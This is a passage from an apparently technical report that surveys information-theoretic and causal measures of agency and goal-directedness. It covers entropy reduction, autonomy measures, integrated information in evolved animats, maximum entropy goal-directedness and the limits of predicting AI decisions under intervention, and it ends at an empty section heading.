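Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, starts from the fact that goal-directed systems are flexible. A single trip from one place to another doesn't show that a car is self-driving, but a car that reaches the same car park from anywhere in the city, in any traffic, probably is. Its many starting states lead to a few final states, so the entropy of its position falls. Samengo argues that whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can treat its final states as a goal.

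But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the car started must still exist in something that the observer isn't tracking. For example, suppose the room with 16 possible temperatures now has a heater that always makes up the difference exactly. The entropy of the room's temperature falls from 4 bits to 0, but the gas meter now has 16 equally likely readings, one for each kind of weather. If we count the meter as part of the system, the entropy is 4 bits both before and after.

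Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a sliding door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. Someone who could not see the demon might say that the gas wants to shrink, which would predict its behaviour quite well. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that the demon can in principle do this without using energy, provided it has enough blank memory to record the molecules. The entropy of the gas falls, but the total entropy of the gas and the demon stays the same.

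The demon eventually runs out of blank memory, and erasing used memory takes energy. A system that reaches its goal repeatedly therefore needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder. An animal takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. Samengo calls this "metabolism", in a broad sense that includes machines.

She concludes that observers create agents by choosing what to leave out. A plant seems to grow because we count the new leaves in spring as part of the plant, but not the dead ones on the ground in autumn.

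The physics is sound, but equating a fall in entropy with a goal is less convincing, because it gives a goal to the ball in the bowl. Samengo accepts that even a trivial fall in entropy is enough, but adds that observers only bother to ascribe a purpose when the source of the order is hidden or would take too many resources to represent. If the demon stopped working every weekend, the theory that the gas has the goal of shrinking would fail on those days, and the observer would need a better one. Her account explains why few people ascribe a goal to the ball, since anyone can see the slope, but not why people still ascribe one to the mouse after a biologist has told them how its brain works.

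Lowering entropy is not necessary for success either, as the poker player showed. Someone who shuffles a new pack of cards wants to raise it. Entropy does fall if we record only whether a pack is shuffled, because packs in all sorts of conditions end up well shuffled. But this again makes the result depend on which variables the observer picks.

### How far a system determines itself

Even if observers can draw the border anywhere, some borders may be better than others. One idea is that a real system determines its own future to some extent, whereas an arbitrary collection of parts does not. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) tentatively proposed measuring this self-determination by how much information a system's present state adds about its next state once the history of its environment is known.

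Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, used similar quantities to define biological individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. They wanted a method that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what kind of life to expect, so it could not rely on cell membranes or reproduction. In many ant species, most workers never reproduce, and neither does the colony as a whole, but the colony still persists and adapts. Krakauer and colleagues also allowed individuality to come in degrees, and one individual to contain others.

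Let S be the present state of the system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. Their three measures are

A* = I(S′;S)

A = I(S′;S|E)

nC = I(S′;E|S)

A* is the amount of information the system's present state gives about its future state. A is the amount it gives when the environment's state is already known, and is the one-step-history version of the measure Bertschinger and colleagues proposed. nC is the amount of information the environment's state adds about the system's future when the system's present state is already known. It is the transfer entropy from environment to system. Krakauer and colleagues associate A* with organisms, A with colonies such as groups of microbes, and nC with structures that depend on their surroundings, such as vortices in a heated fluid.

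The smallest example has one bit for the system and one for the environment. Suppose the system's two states are equally likely and a random environment is a fresh coin toss at every step.

| What happens at each step | A* (bits) | A (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System keeps its state, environment is random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System copies a random environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System copies an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
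| System keeps its state, environment copies it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System flips whenever a random environment is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A system that copies an unchanging environment gets the same scores as an unchanging system that its environment copies. In both cases the two bits soon agree and never change, so observation alone can't show which one controls the other. According to Bertschinger and colleagues, A works well for a system that cannot influence its environment, while A* suits a system that fully controls it. We therefore have to know the direction of control before we can choose between the measures. We could find it by flipping the system's bit by hand, since the bit would flip back in the first case and stay flipped in the second. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure for cases where the researcher knows how the parts interact.

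The last row of the table is a harder case. It describes the lamp from the previous section, with the clicks of the Geiger counter as its environment. The lamp's next state is S xor E, which is 1 when exactly one of S and E is 1. Knowing E alone doesn't help predict the lamp's next state, yet the transfer entropy from environment to lamp is a full bit, which is the kind of overstatement James and colleagues objected to. A attributes the whole bit to the system and nC attributes the same bit to the environment, although the lamp's next state contains only one bit. Intervening doesn't settle which attribution is right, because flipping either S or E changes the result.

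Partial information decomposition is meant to avoid counting the bit twice. It divides the information about the system's next state into what only the system supplies, what only the environment supplies, what either could supply alone, and what they supply only together. The lamp's bit is entirely of the last kind. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to calculate the division in less clear-cut cases.

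Krakauer and colleagues simulated noisy versions of the two-bit example and found similar patterns. When the environment had a memory, a system that depended strongly on the environment had high A* but low A and nC. When the next state depended mainly on the combination of system and environment, A and nC were almost indistinguishable.

None of these quantities is a sign of a goal. A rock that lies in one of eight places has an A* of 3 bits and an nC of 0, so by these measures it is highly individual. If the cheese moves at random between trials, the choices of a mouse that always finds it have an A* of 0 and an nC of 1 bit, so the mouse seems to be entirely controlled by its surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues recognise that something completely insensitive to its environment is not adaptive. To distinguish living things from other persistent things, they suggest looking for mechanisms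 that monitor internal states and correct deviations. This criterion is close to the cyberneticists' negative feedback, and the three measures do not capture it.

### A border that keeps growing

Krakauer and colleagues propose finding where an individual ends by starting with a small system and adding variables from its environment for as long as this increases its individuality. But A and A* can never fall when the system grows. Adding the rock to the mouse, for example, raises A* by 3 bits, although the two are unrelated. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that finding precise borders would require a penalty for size.

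They also suggest that adding something to the system is justified if it increases individuality and reduces the influence of the environment. This criterion excludes the rock, which never influenced the mouse, but it can include the cheese. If nothing else that we track affects where the cheese goes, adding it raises A* from 0 to 1 bit and lowers nC from 1 bit to 0, which would give us grounds for counting the uneaten cheese as part of the mouse.

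*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter criterion. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. Since A* never falls when something is added, this criterion needs a measure of prediction that accounts for size, and the border may depend on how heavily that measure penalises large groups.

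Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for separating a system from its environment (quoted in Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, *The structure of intentional action*). Such a method would have to identify how the system is organised, and nobody knew how to do that with an algorithm.

### Animats that catch blocks

Integrated information theory uses the causal connections inside a system to determine where the system ends. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it as a theory of consciousness. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, but others, including some who reject the theory, thought the letter unfair.

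The theory's main quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system is more than a collection of separate parts. To calculate it, we set the system into each of its possible states and work out how the state of each part constrains the states that come before and after. For example, an AND gate switches on only if both its inputs are on. Finding the gate on leaves one of the four possible input states, a constraint of 2 bits, while finding it off leaves three, a constraint of 0.415 bits. We then cut the system in two at the place where the cut destroys the least constraint. Φ is roughly the amount destroyed.

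According to the theory, a system's real border is around the set of parts that has a higher Φ than any smaller or larger set that overlaps it. This solves the problem of the rock, because we can cut between a brain and a rock without losing anything, so the Φ of the two together is zero.

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) applied the theory to animats, simple artificial creatures in a computer game. Small blocks were food, which an animat had to catch, and large ones were dangerous. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) describe the set-up in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. A block falls from a height of 36 units while drifting left or right. The world is 16 units wide, and a block that leaves on one side reappears on the other. The animat below is three units wide and can move one unit left or right at each step. It has two sensors with a gap between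 them, and each sensor switches on when part of the block is directly above it.

In the simplest task, the animat had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Only the large blocks could switch on both sensors at once, so a single reading may have been enough to tell a block's size. To tell which way a block was drifting, the animat had to combine readings from at least two moments.

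Each animat's brain had at most eight on/off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. The brains started with no connections. Random mutations changed their wiring, and the animats that caught and avoided the most blocks had the most descendants. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 independent populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

Six of these 13 perfect strains had brains with recurrent connections, in which elements influence each other in a loop. In the others, signals ran only one way, from sensors through hidden elements to motors. A one-way brain always has a Φ of zero because at least one part is not constrained by the rest. In the recurrent example that Albantakis discusses, the system's border under the theory contains only two hidden elements. The sensors are outside because nothing in the brain influences them, and the motors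 are outside because they influence nothing in the brain.

Anyone watching either kind of animat would say that it was trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Albantakis agrees that this describes the behaviour perfectly, but she denies that it shows the animat has a goal. She built the rule about blocks into the selection process herself. She knows every element of the one-way brain, which is a cascade of switches with no natural border around it, so there is no unified thing for the goal to belong to. She attributes the animats' apparent intention to the people watching them.

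Finding that the brain holds information about blocks would not change her mind. To measure that information, a researcher must first choose which features of the world to look for, so the information is meaningful to the researcher. There was also little of it. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements held only about 0.6 bits of information about such features beyond what their sensors showed at that moment.

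Albantakis does not claim that the recurrent animats have goals either. She thinks that having goals of one's own requires an integrated system with an enormous number of internal mechanisms. She seems right that integration alone is not enough, since two switches that copy each other at every step are integrated but have no goals. Her reason for making integration necessary is more open to dispute. On this report's working definition, both kinds of animat are goal-directed, because they get to small blocks from any starting position and would move differently if the block moved differently. Someone who accepts that definition can agree with every fact about the wiring and reply that Albantakis is instead asking whether there is anyone for whom the goal matters.

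The thermostat shows why the choice of system boundary matters. Signals inside it run one way, from sensor to switch to heater, so its Φ is zero. The loop that makes it useful runs through the room, and we can use the theory to find that loop only if we include the room among the parts we analyse.

Integration did seem to help in difficult tasks. Albantakis and her colleagues had other animats catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of sizes 4 and 5, a task that required a memory of at least three time steps. They found that Φ rose more during evolution when the task demanded more memory, and that animats with fewer or less reliable sensors or motors also evolved more integrated brains. A one-way network with enough elements could in principle perform any of these tasks, but the animats had only four hidden elements, and loops can store memories using few elements. So high integration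 is some evidence that a system evolved to do something difficult with few parts.

### Measures of autonomy compared

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many of these measures on the same agents. The agents had to follow a winding path on which symbols marked left and right turns. The symbols' meanings were fixed in one condition but changed from trial to trial in two others, where it helped to work them out and remember them. Of 150 evolved agents, 97 completed every path, and their brains were wired very differently from one another.

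She calculated A using four steps of each agent's sensor readings as the history of its environment. It was close to zero when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when they did not. In the condition with two changing symbols, the extra bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant left. A hardly varied between agents within each condition, so it seems to reflect the task more than the agent.

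The causal version of A, which sets the agent's states by intervention instead of recording those that occur naturally, varied considerably within each condition. The share of the causes of an agent's movements that lay in its hidden elements also varied considerably, and it did not correlate with any other proposed measure of autonomy. An agent could therefore rank high on one kind of autonomy and low on another. These were tiny networks in a single kind of task, but they are also the easiest case, because Albantakis knew every rule that governed them.

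### Intention from behaviour alone

While Albantakis wants to look inside a system, Pandžić and colleagues propose to recognise intentional action from the statistics of actions and events alone. They take five features from neuroscience and give each a measure:

- *Conflict*: the action remains uncertain even when one knows what is happening in the environment.
- *Control*: the agent acts as it does despite distracting events that made the action less likely.
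- *Memory*: past actions carry information about the next one.
- *Endogeny*: no single event adds much information about the next action for someone who knows the previous one.
- *Complexity*: events taken together carry information about the action that none of them carries alone, as in xor.

An action counts as more intentional the more fully it shows all five features. No single feature is enough, since someone who picks actions by throwing a die would score high on conflict.

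Pandžić and colleagues admit that they have not tested the model on any data and don't know how to justify the border it assumes between action and environment. The model also handles simple cases poorly. The mouse that always runs to the cheese, which had no choice in the previous section, has no conflict or endogeny here, so it scores like a reflex. Two of the features are also hard to reconcile. A distracting event can make an action less likely only if it carries some information about that action, but no single event is supposed to carry much. The model might still be useful for identifying elaborate plans, which are closer to what people usually mean by an intention than running to visible cheese.

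### Finding agents in unlabelled data

All these measures need someone to propose a system first. A more ambitious project is to take a table of numbers that change over time, without any labels, and have a program find the agents in it. One researcher posted such a program on an online forum. It looks for groups of variables with a Markov blanket around them, in the following steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly ever change.
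2. Sort the rest into a chosen number of clusters, putting variables together if they share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, ignoring any leak of information smaller than some amount ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce the number of clusters and return to step 2.
5. Divide the variables in each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything outside it as external.

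The leak is necessary because a perfectly sealed agent could not learn anything from its surroundings or act on them.

The researcher tried the program on a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. Controllers that interacted or shared resources soon merged into a single agent. Controllers that did exactly the same thing also merged. For example, a row of identical solar panels responding to the same sunlight came out as one agent, even though no panel affected any other. The program misclassified variables that seldom changed, so the researcher rewrote the controllers to change state more often.

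The program therefore relied on a good deal of human preparation. Someone had already divided the simulated world into separate variables, chosen the initial number of clusters and the size of the permitted leak, and made sure that the controllers were active enough to be detected. The researcher says that the program cannot yet find agents in real data. It also looks only for agents' borders, not their goals. The proposed next step is to infer each agent's goal from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, but as we saw earlier, almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

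Some of the errors come from grouping variables by mutual information. A mouse that always finds the cheese shares a full bit with it, so the two are good candidates for the same cluster. Xor causes the opposite error. Suppose a controller acts only when exactly one of its sensor and its memory is on, and each is independently on half the time. Any two of sensor, memory and action share zero bits, so comparing them in pairs gives no evidence that they belong together, although any two determine the third.

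*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) addresses the problem of the solar panels. Two exact copies have the same content, so no property of that content can tell them apart. The paper proposes measuring how separate they are under intervention. If we shade one panel, the other carries on as before, so the two no longer look like one thing. This measurement requires intervening on the system, so it can't be made from past observations alone.

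### How much data a border needs

So far we have mostly assumed that we know the exact probabilities. In practice researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of observations, and the obvious method, which treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, makes mutual information look too high on average. Suppose that two variables each have 16 equally likely states and are completely independent. Their true mutual information is zero. With 1,000 samples spread over 256 combinations, each combination comes up about four times on average, but some come up once and others eight times. The calculation interprets this unevenness as a correlation. For variables with a and b states and N samples, the average error is approximately

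(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Here it is 225/1,386, or about 0.16 bits, which is more than half the information that the 80% mouse's moves carry about the cheese.

Transfer entropy needs even more data because it also conditions on the past of the process being predicted. If that past also has 16 states, there are 4,096 combinations, and it takes 16,000 samples to bring the error back down to about 0.16 bits.

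The error grows quickly with the size of the system. Suppose we toss 20 coins 1,000 times and calculate the mutual information between the first ten and the last ten. Each group has 1,024 possible states, so almost every toss of all 20 coins gives a combination that never comes up again. One half then seems to determine the other, and the estimate comes out at about 8 bits, although the coins are independent. The same error occurs when we estimate A* by comparing a system's successive states, so large systems seem to determine their own future even if they don't. A* tends to favour large systems even when the probabilities are exact, and this error adds to that tendency.

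Searching for the best border makes overestimation worse. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which gives 254 ways for 8 variables and more than a million for 20. Some of these borders will score highly by chance, and a search for the highest score will select them. Even if every comparison involved only two independent 16-state variables and 1,000 samples, the highest of a million independent estimates would be about 0.25 bits, compared with an average of 0.16.

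Researchers can correct for some of this. They can shuffle one variable in time, which destroys any real connection, and see how much mutual information they still estimate. They can also choose the border using half the data and test it on the other half, so that a border that did well by luck loses its advantage. Neither precaution helps if an unrecorded variable drives both sides of the border. The correlation is then real and will persist with more data, but the border may still be in the wrong place.

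## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Even with the right border and unlimited data, an observer still has to work out whether the system inside pursues a goal. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, as we saw with the compressed policy, so finding one that fits is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts the system's actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies Dennett's test for ascribing goals, which is whether they help to predict behaviour.

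### How the score works

For the mouse that chooses between left and right, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Draw a causal model that shows which variables influence which. The cue influences the move, and the cue and the move together determine whether the mouse eats.
2. Choose a decision variable, here the move, and a target variable, here whether the mouse eats.
3. Choose a utility function over the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
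4. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
5. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, by comparing the average logarithm of the probability that each gives them.
6. Subtract the average logarithm for a prediction that treats all moves as equally likely.

The fourth step allows for different levels of competence, because a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. We take the most random policy at each level of success so that we assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it achieves it.

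When there is only one decision to make, these most random policies all have the form

p_β(a|s) = exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

where U(s,a) is the average utility of action a in situation s, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the compressed policy without the term for habitual actions, and β can now be negative. If there are n possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(A|S)] + ln n

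For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, the best prediction uses β = ln 2, because exp(ln 2) is 2, exp(−ln 2) is 1/2, and 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. (The compressed policy gave twice this value because the utilities of success and failure then differed by 1 instead of 2.) The average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes the right way is perfectly predictable from its goal and scores 0.69 nats.

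The score can be read as the evidence a typical move provides for the goal over pure chance. If the first mouse goes the right way in eight of ten trials, its moves are about seven times as probable under the best goal-based prediction as under coin tosses. If the second mouse goes the right way in all ten, the ratio is 1,024.

An observer who has only a record of the mouse's moves can average over that record instead. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it tends to be too high when the record is short, because the observer uses the same moves to choose β and to calculate the estimate. Suppose a mouse moves at random and we watch it make two choices. Half the time, both choices are right or both are wrong, and the estimate is 0.69. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.35, although the true score is zero.

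### What the score adds to mutual information

A score of 0.19 nats is 0.278 bits, which is also the mutual information between this mouse's cue and its move. Mutual information compares what the mouse does in each situation with what it does overall, while MEG compares it with a fair coin toss. The two comparisons are the same here because the mouse goes left and right equally often overall.

They differ when the mouse favours one side. The table shows scores for two possible goals, eating cheese and being on the left, with all quantities in nats.

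| Mouse's behaviour | Cheese is on the left | Mutual information | MEG for cheese | MEG for being on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 50% of trials | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always right | 50% of trials | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 50% of trials | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% of trials | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Right 80% of the time on each side | 90% of trials | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
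| Always goes left | 90% of trials | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

If a mouse always goes left, its behaviour shares no information with the cue, yet it gets the highest possible score for the goal of being on the left. This seems right, since an animal can pursue a fixed place without looking at anything. The last row is more awkward, because the same mouse scores 0.37 for the goal of eating cheese when the cheese is usually on the left, even though it would go left wherever the cheese was.

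This is because the score for a given goal depends only on the mouse's average utility. The logarithm of the formula is βU(s,a) − ln Z(s), and the second term does not depend on what the mouse does. A mouse that follows the cue correctly 90% of the time would therefore also score 0.37. The score also depends only on average utility over a series of decisions, when the system can see the full state of its surroundings. So on any one task, MEG ranks systems that do better than chance in the same order as their average success. MEG adds a common scale, in nats, for comparing how much evidence success at different tasks provides.

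### Scale, limits and intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. With the compressed policy, we could infer only the product of β and utility from behaviour. This ambiguity does not affect MEG, because computing it involves trying every value of β. If we instead fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always found the cheese look more goal-directed, because its average log probability would rise from −0.13 with the utilities above to −0.02.

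The score is never negative, and it cannot exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. Ten choices between left and right can score at most 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats. A reader found a mistake in the original proof that the score cannot be negative, but it is easy to fix. Purely random choice is always one of the candidate predictions and scores zero, so the best candidate cannot score less.

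A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. If nothing the mouse does affects the weather, every policy achieves the same average utility for sunshine. The goal then predicts only random choice, so the mouse cannot count as pursuing sunshine even if it comes out only on sunny days.

Another theorem covers goals that serve other goals. Suppose the mouse's move affects its weight tomorrow only through whether it eats today. Then the mouse must score at least as highly for some utility function over eating as for any utility function over its weight. The same holds whenever an intermediate variable blocks every path of influence and correlation between the decision and the later target. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we need not look far into the future for evidence of goals, because an agent that has a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow.

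The mouse's position does not meet this condition, because the cheese's location affects both where the mouse moves and whether it eats. A mouse that follows the cheese wants to be on the left only when the cheese is there, so it scores 0.69 for eating and zero for being on the left.

The theorem makes goals easier to detect but harder to tell apart. If the mouse cares only about its weight, it will still score at least as highly for eating as for weight, so we cannot use the higher score to determine which of the two it wants for its own sake.

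### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know the system's goal, we can choose a target and take the highest score over all utility functions of that target. In the mouse example, the target is whether the mouse eats the cheese. This has only two values, so apart from scale we only need to try three utility functions: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent.

If utility is restricted to a target, we can no longer make every compressed policy optimal by assigning utilities directly to actions. For example, suppose a mouse always goes left, although cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse eats, no choice of utilities explains why it always goes left.

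For a longer series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts β gradually. From a starting value of β, it calculates the corresponding policy backwards from the last decision, so that each choice takes account of how random the later ones will be. It then compares the policy's average utility with the real system's, and raises β if the real system does better or lowers it if the real system does worse. If the algorithm starts from random choice for the 80% mouse, β rises until the predicted mouse also eats 80% of the time.

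The procedure always finds the best β because the predictive score has a single peak. When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts its weights along with β. The score may then have many peaks, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

The algorithm doesn't need an explicit causal model, but it does require the ability to try different policies in the system's environment. A film of a wild mouse would not be enough unless we also knew what would have happened if the mouse had turned the other way. MacDermott and colleagues note that the calculation may be infeasible for large problems.

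### An agent beside a cliff

One test of the method used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind carries it one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

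In the first experiment, the agent acted at random on a proportion ε of steps and took the best action on the rest. At ε = 0.1, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At ε = 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and by ε = 0.9 both were below 0.1. This decline is expected, since an agent that acts almost at random does not appear to pursue any goal.

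The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising for an agent that took the best action at least nine times in ten. A likely explanation is that the score for a known goal depends only on average reward, and random steps beside a cliff lower that average a lot. MEG's candidate policies make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward, while this agent was as likely to act at random near the edge as anywhere else.

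In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal region varied from one to four squares.

| Squares in goal region | Score for true reward | Score for best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A mouse facing four doors shows why the score for the true reward falls. Suppose the mouse always takes the first door. If only that door leads to cheese, its score for the goal of getting cheese is ln 4, or 1.39. If a second door also leads to cheese, the most random successful policy uses each of the two half the time, so the score is only 0.69. If all four doors lead to cheese, the score is zero. The mouse's score for the narrower goal of going through the first door is 1.39 in every case. Similarly, the agent in CliffWorld always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded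 only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, the search should have found a function that scored at least as high, so it evidently missed the best one. The score for the true reward also rose slightly from three goal squares to four, which does not fit the simple rule that easier goals score lower.

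### Easy goals and reversed goals

Because easy goals score low, a thirsty animal beside a lake may score near zero for drinking, even if it badly wants water. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, MEG measures the evidence for a goal, and where almost any behaviour leads to water, drinking is little evidence that the animal was trying to drink. We therefore cannot compare how strongly two animals pursue their goals by comparing their scores in different surroundings.

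Their upper limit can similarly be reached only if there is a single best policy. If several are equally good, each scores less than the maximum, because chance is more likely to produce one of them. The candidates at intermediate levels of success cause another problem. Suppose a mouse always takes the middle-sized of three pieces of cheese, whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2 from smallest to largest. On average, it does as well as a mouse that chooses at random, so it scores zero for that utility function, even though its behaviour is completely regular. A utility function that prefers middle-sized pieces gives the mouse a score of ln 3, or about 1.10. The zero is a reasonable score for the goal of getting the largest piece, but it does not show that the mouse has no goal.

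The mouse that always flees the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, as high as the mouse that always finds it. This is because MEG allows β to be negative, and the worst possible performance is as regular as the best. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores by arguing that neither performance is likely to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random choice. The mouse that flees the cheese would then score −0.69 for wanting cheese and +0.69 for avoiding it.

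This distinguishes the two mice when someone has specified the goal. If the goal is unknown, the search will treat the fleeing mouse as avoiding cheese, as the compressed policy did, and give it a score of 0.69 again.

### What to measure

The score also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. The score may also be close to zero because the observer left out the variables relevant to the system's goal. This could happen if a mouse is following a trail of water and we record only whether it finds cheese. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

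Even simple objects can score highly with suitable variables. Suppose someone releases a ball on the left or right side of a bowl with equal probability. If we treat the direction it rolls as a decision and the bottom as the target, the ball always rolls the correct way and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly also scores 0.69 per decision if the room is too cold and too warm equally often. A bacterium that occasionally swims on when it should tumble, or the reverse, scores less per decision than the ball or the thermostat.

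MEG cannot establish whether a ball makes decisions, because someone has to choose the decision variable first. It also compares the goal only with random choice, so it cannot take into account that simple physics predicts the ball just as well without mentioning a goal. Other researchers have compared the goal with a description of the system as a mere device.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

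*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, tests the definition with a series of odd cases. In the first, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. No strategy can succeed, so wandering at random is as optimal as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

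The theorem about influence seems to resolve this, since the mouse scores zero. That score means that supposing the mouse wants cheese predicts its moves no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But the scale is the same in every grid, so a score of zero is still a poor reason to say that the mouse is pursuing cheese. The case does reveal a different weakness, because a mouse that carefully checks every place where it used to find cheese would also score zero, although most people would say that it was looking for cheese.

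In the second case, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is trivially optimal. Its MEG is zero because it has only one option and ln 1 is zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may deal with this case. But the score still depends on how we describe the stone. If we list eight places where it might be next and treat staying put as the goal, it scores ln 8, or 2.08, because it always stays where it is.

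The third case replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the target is only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy succeeds and the score is zero. If the target also includes the route, the mouse's choices may matter and the score may be positive. The result therefore depends on the formal model, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue. But the measure is designed to give a low score when a goal is easy to achieve, and this case resembles such a goal.

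Their last case is harder to answer. Two mice smell the same cheese, observe each other and choose at the same time. If each mouse's move influences the other's, the causal model contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. Letting each mouse see only the other's previous move would remove the loop, but not the strategic problem. If the mice are competing and one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing.

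If the second mouse had fixed habits, one could treat it as part of the environment and measure the first mouse alone. This doesn't work with a clever rival, because the calculation requires trying other policies for the first mouse, and the rival would respond differently to each. Game theory offers ways to model such rivals, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

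Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and it might know its target only as something yellow. If all the cheese in the grid is yellow, MEG gives the same score for reaching cheese as for reaching something yellow. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Most of their cases don't require so strong a conclusion, since two observers who agree on the variables will calculate the same score. The observers may still disagree about whether those were the right variables.

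### When circumstances change

Putting yellow plastic in one corner and white cheese in another would distinguish those two goals. MEG measures predictions only in the circumstances where we observed the system, so it ignores how the mouse would respond to the plastic. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying the measure to altered environments in future work.

They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose two mice differ only in which way they turn at the first junction. One enters a maze, where it follows the smell of cheese through 20 further junctions, and the other enters an empty room. The first mouse has many more chances to show that it is pursuing cheese, although the second would have behaved the same way in the maze.

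Knowing a system's goal does not always let us predict what it will do in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether we can predict an AI system's decisions after an intervention. They assume that the system chooses actions that maximise utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it.

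In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either normal or abnormal. The first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the AI prefers the second. Doctors then start giving every patient another drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The AI's choice now depends on what it believes about patients whose blood pressure would have been abnormal without the drug.

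Before the change, 40% of patients had normal blood pressure. The second treatment worked for all of these patients and the first for half. For the other 60%, the data do not show what would happen if their blood pressure were normal. The second treatment could therefore work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and the first for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an AI that fits everything we have observed could prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the observations. One predicts success rates of 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, while the other predicts 80% and 40%.

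If 90% of patients had started with normal blood pressure and each treatment had worked as well for them, the ranges would have been 45% to 55% for the first treatment and 90% to 100% for the second. We could then have been sure that the AI would choose the second. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when observers can rule out a decision in this way, and it is more likely to hold if the new circumstances were common in the data. A high MEG score therefore gives us good reason to expect similar behaviour in familiar circumstances, but less reason in unfamiliar ones, even if we have identified the goal correctly.

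### Separating effort from ability

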